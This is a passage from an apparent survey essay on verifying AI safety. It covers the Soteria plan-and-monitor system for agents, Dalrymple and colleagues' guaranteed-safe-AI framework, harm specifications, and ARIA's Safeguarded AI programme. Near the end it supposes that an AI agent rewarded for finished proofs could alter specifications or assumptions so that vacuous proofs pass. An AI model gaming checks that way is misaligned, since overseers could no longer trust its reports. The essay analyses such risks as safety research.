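| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria had the highest success rate in all twelve comparisons and 100% conformance throughout. As with Agent-C, the conformance figure largely follows from the system's design. He and colleagues also measured conformance against rules that they corrected and extended while auditing the results. They did not compare Soteria with Agent-C, and the two studies used different models and benchmark versions, so the figures do not show which system is better.

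He et al. credit the verified plan with much of the improvement, but their breakdown of the airline results only partly supports this. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 32% with an unverified plan and did not change when the plan was verified. Adding ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures raised it to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. The agent completed 62% of the tasks with or without the monitor, so the monitor's contribution was to stop it from breaking rules while completing them. However, none of these configurations used the monitor without a plan, and the agent may need the plan to recover when the monitor blocks a call.

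The file and document tasks require the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. A monitor that only blocks calls cannot enforce this, because an agent that forgets to do so makes no wrong call. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes the read, and checks again when the agent finishes.

Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 both completed fewer of these tasks with Soteria enforcing the rules than without guardrails. Opus 4.6 completed eight of the 43 with Soteria and 13 without, though only five of those 13 were within the rules. When an agent fails a task under enforcement, the rules may leave no way to do it, or the agent may have missed one. Success rates can't distinguish these cases, but a realisability check on each task could.

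## Guaranteed safe AI: from specification to working system

Soteria can certify an agent's plan because it has contracts that describe what each tool may return, rules that the agent must keep, and a program that checks the plan against both. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to do the same for AI systems that act in the physical world and in society. Their proposal has three components:

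- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee from these three components. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification in the model, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

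### The premises

"Guaranteed safe AI is safe" is close to being true by definition, like the harmlessness of a "sound" assistant. To get from the definition to a working system, we need five premises:

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Someone can write a specification of acceptable effects | Validation and consistency |
| Someone can build a world model that covers whatever may happen | Truth about the world |
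| Some policy meets the specification in that model | Realisability |
| Someone can produce such a policy, and it is useful | Production |
| A verifier can certify the policy | Proof of conformance |

Dalrymple and colleagues focus on the specification, the model and the verifier. They deliberately take no position on how to produce the AI system, so they never discuss realisability as a separate premise.

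In the formal definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next for each state and action. The set represents uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. The guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, as if an opponent chose among them. Whether any policy can achieve this is a question of realisability, with the world model as the assumption about the environment.

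A more cautious model therefore makes the specification harder to realise, because every possibility the modellers add gives the opponent another move. If the delivery robot's model assumes that ice never lasts two days, the robot can safely make trips to the Slope. A model that allows ice to last longer is more accurate, but no robot can make those trips safely under its assumptions.

The formal definition also omits the prose definition's conditions that the specification should reflect society's view of acceptable risk and that the model should cover all relevant effects. Without these conditions, every AI system would count as guaranteed safe under a specification that gives every policy a perfect score.

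Some safety specifications are realisable by design. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, gives an example in which the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. A controller that does nothing meets this requirement in every world model, because the requirement covers only harm that inaction would have avoided. The open question is whether a controller can meet it while also doing something useful, such as balancing an electricity grid better than existing methods do.

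### Levels of specification, and an example

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to writing specifications by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded:

| Level | Specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for a few properties that are easy to express |
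| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with neural networks that recognise human concepts |
| 5 | Parts written by AI and all audited by humans |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | A complete account of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The ranking does not reflect whether a specification can be met. Every system meets Level 0, but at Level 7 people may want incompatible things, in which case no system could meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues do exclude scores without an upper limit, because complete satisfaction, which would relieve the pressure to optimise further, must "at least be conceivable". This condition is weak, since the assistant's two-line document has no unlimited score and still no strategy meets it.

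One of the paper's eight examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA:

- The specification requires it to reject sequences that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept sequences with potential benefits for health.
- The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease.
- The AI system is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative bound.

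As worded, the specification is satisfiable but not strongly satisfiable. If a customer orders a sequence that could help produce both a vaccine and a pathogen, the system must both accept and reject it. The bound on risk removes this conflict by giving rejection priority, but the system then rejects some useful orders. The number it rejects depends on the bound and on how well the model can distinguish dangerous sequences from harmless ones.

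### Can anyone specify harm?

The paper's appendix suggests a definition of harm. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility that counts as normal in the context. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a medical AI has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it. Each patient's utility is 0.9 if treated and 0.2 if untreated, and the default for each is 0.5. If we apply the definition to each patient separately, treating either one harms the other, and treating neither harms both. "Never cause harm" is then a precise specification that no system can satisfy. Lowering the default to 0.2 would resolve the conflict, but someone would have to justify that choice. Dalrymple and colleagues call their definition only a starting point.

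An argument from 2025 uses information theory to conclude that nobody can specify harm completely. Let O be whether an action is really harmful, and S what the specification implies about it. The entropy H(O) measures our uncertainty about O, and the mutual information I(O; S) is the part of this uncertainty that the specification removes. In general

I(O; S) ≤ H(O)

and the two sides are equal only if the specification settles every case. According to the argument, they are never equal, because harm depends on facts and values outside the specification. The inequality is standard mathematics. The premise that something about harm always escapes the specification is more debatable, and it is already very close to the conclusion.

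Even if the conclusion is right, it is about the specification, not the system. An incomplete specification can be realisable, and a system can provably conform to it, but the proof would establish less than people wanted.

A specification can also prevent all harm without being complete. Suppose 1% of the possible actions are harmful, and a cautious rule forbids 10% of them, including all the harmful ones. H(O) is then about 0.081 bits, and the rule removes 0.034 bits, or 42%, of this uncertainty. The rest remains because most of the forbidden actions are harmless, but a system that obeys the rule does no harm.

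Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The argument from 2025 still partly applies to them, because someone has to know that the specification covers every harmful action. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a proxy for harm that works well in normal situations may fail when a capable system optimises for it. Forbidding more actions reduces this risk, but makes it less likely that any system can satisfy the specification and still be useful.

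### Designing systems that can be verified

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are also among the paper's authors, made a bolder case in 2023 in *Provably safe systems*, which they subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) They propose to design systems from the start so that someone can verify them. As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, the plan works as follows:

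1. AI replaces neural networks with ordinary software that can be verified. It either writes the software from scratch or extracts the algorithm that a network has learned.
2. AI searches for a proof that the software meets its specification, and a simple program of a few hundred lines checks the proof. Humans have to trust this checker but don't have to understand the proof.
3. The software runs on hardware that also comes with proofs, from sensors and memory to processors, and that reveals any tampering.

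Designers can avoid undecidability because they choose which program to verify, but a verifiable program may not be able to do everything a neural network does. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are simpler than any policy that plays chess well. It may therefore be easier to leave the policy as it is and check its moves against a model of the rules.

Dalrymple's programme document describes a way to do this at run time, called the black-box simplex architecture. Before each action, a fast verifier must certify that a backup controller could very likely still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier cannot certify this in time, the backup takes over, and the previous certificate already covers its recovery. The backup is a witness for the safety requirement, much like the proper response in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It does not have to be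 good at the task, but it must exist, and a delivery robot on the icy Slope has no such backup.

### Objections about the physical world

Critics reply that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world in symbols precisely enough. They cite the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what a defective transistor might do. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

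The critics consider DNA screening even harder. They think the only precise way to predict how a new virus affects people is to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Gathering the data to start a simulation of a human body would be another huge task.

Defenders say that this misreads the proposal, which includes much narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which a machine could feasibly enforce by comparing each order with a list. But their longer example requires rejecting *any* sequence that could be used to make something harmful, including new pathogens that would not be on a list. The critics are right that meeting this broader requirement would take a much better model of biology.

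Dalrymple and colleagues also address the worry that the world is too complex to model, partly by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps should meet it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound falls from 90% after 100 steps to 37% after 1,000. Someone also has to justify the value of ε.

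Human behaviour is especially hard to predict, so one proposal is for the model to list a range of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. This avoids false precision, but a wide enough range can make the specification unrealisable, just as "never be in an accident" is unrealisable for a car in traffic.

A more ambitious response is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This inference seems hasty, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do and everything that might happen in response. The system's own model of the world also needn't be one that humans can audit.

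Dalrymple and colleagues say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes its assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because regulators and outsiders can then challenge them. But stating assumptions does not make them true, and approaches that offer only estimates have less to prove.

Much of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. The critics accept that models of this kind are useful but object to calling the results guarantees. This objection is stronger against Tegmark and Omohundro's proofs of safety than against a stated limit on the probability of failure.

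### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system. Dalrymple directed its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme and described the original plan in his 2024 thesis. He wanted to create a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which AI helps experts write world models and specifications, searches for proofs, and trains a controller that can be verified. Users would deploy the controller only after a checker accepted a proof that, for every starting condition in a large family, the probability of unsafe behaviour stays below an agreed limit.

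Each of the programme's three technical areas was meant to answer a doubt:

| Area in 2024 | Doubt it was meant to answer | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded, and renamed "Tooling" |
| Machine learning | Training a system that provably meets the specification would not be competitive | Cancelled |
| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | Redirected, at first to cybersecurity |

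These doubts do not include the possibility that no system can meet the specification. Success in the machine learning area would have ruled out this possibility too, by producing a system that does. Failure would have been harder to interpret, because the training method might have been poor or the specification impossible to meet.

The applications area started with a broad search. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes nine teams across the UK working on quantitative safety guarantees. One team in the programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

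ARIA planned to give one organisation an £18 million grant for machine learning, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It stopped the selection soon afterwards. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably not have selected any of the applicants.

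ARIA then dropped the second phase of the applications area, which would have funded work on physical systems. According to the programme's website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a way to deploy AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and it now considers that assumption refuted.

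Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann published version 2.0 of the thesis in *Safeguarded AI*. It adds a political reason for the change. The original plan was to build an international consensus that the most advanced AI should be used only with such guarantees. Dalrymple had thought countries and companies might agree to this if it took less than 15 years and provided more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. Ammann now thinks a timely consensus is less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead.

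The £18 million went to the tooling area, which is building an open-source toolkit for large numbers of AI agents to write formal models and proofs. The applications area has started with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, argues that defenders can in principle describe every possible attack that consists only of sending bits through wires. It excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and cites estimates that purely digital attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

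This makes the premise about the world much easier to satisfy, because the world here is now mostly code and hardware that engineers designed. There is also a precedent in a project of the American defence agency DARPA, where formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

The programme combines proofs with adversarial testing. In each eight-week cycle, a team is to spend six weeks building and verifying a component, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. ARIA's reason, given in its call, is that the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may leave out real attacks, and the hardware and software assumed correct in the proof may fail. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight such projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions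 of Android devices.

ARIA decided to drop the second phase before the programme reached the stage at which a gatekeeper was supposed to control something like an electricity grid. It cited the speed of AI progress and the political outlook. These reasons are not evidence that the original goals were unrealisable, but the programme has not shown that they could be met.

### What faster machine proof changes

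Formal verification used to take an enormous amount of work. According to ARIA's call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI is now reducing this work. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which AI models had to write programs, with proofs, from 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These figures are already old, and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 shows how much further AI can now go. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an AI agent that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

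If proofs took almost no effort to find, it would be much easier to certify a system that already conforms to its specification, at least when the system has a proof of manageable length. It would also be easier to produce such a system, because an AI could generate many candidate programs and keep one that it can prove correct. A strong prover could also settle more questions of realisability, either by finding a strategy or by proving that none exists.

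But no prover can make an unrealisable specification realisable. In another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI system translates a program from C into Rust. The translation must be equivalent to the original and must not contain certain kinds of security vulnerability. If the original reveals a password whenever it receives a particular message, an exactly equivalent translation reveals it too. A prover can at best show that no translation meets both requirements. Someone then has to decide which parts of the original behaviour to keep.

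Proofs cannot show that a world model is true, or that the deployed system is the one that was certified. Ammann notes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system they are using.

Vacuous guarantees could even become more common as proofs become easier to produce. Students in the microwave exercise completed their proofs with component requirements that nobody could implement, and an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs could do the same much faster. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests because a proof has to cover all cases. This is true if the statement to be proved is fixed, but an agent that may also change the specification or the assumptions can add a premise that nothing satisfies.

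Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proof search improves. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people audit these by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A realisability check like the one in AGREE would fit well among these tools.
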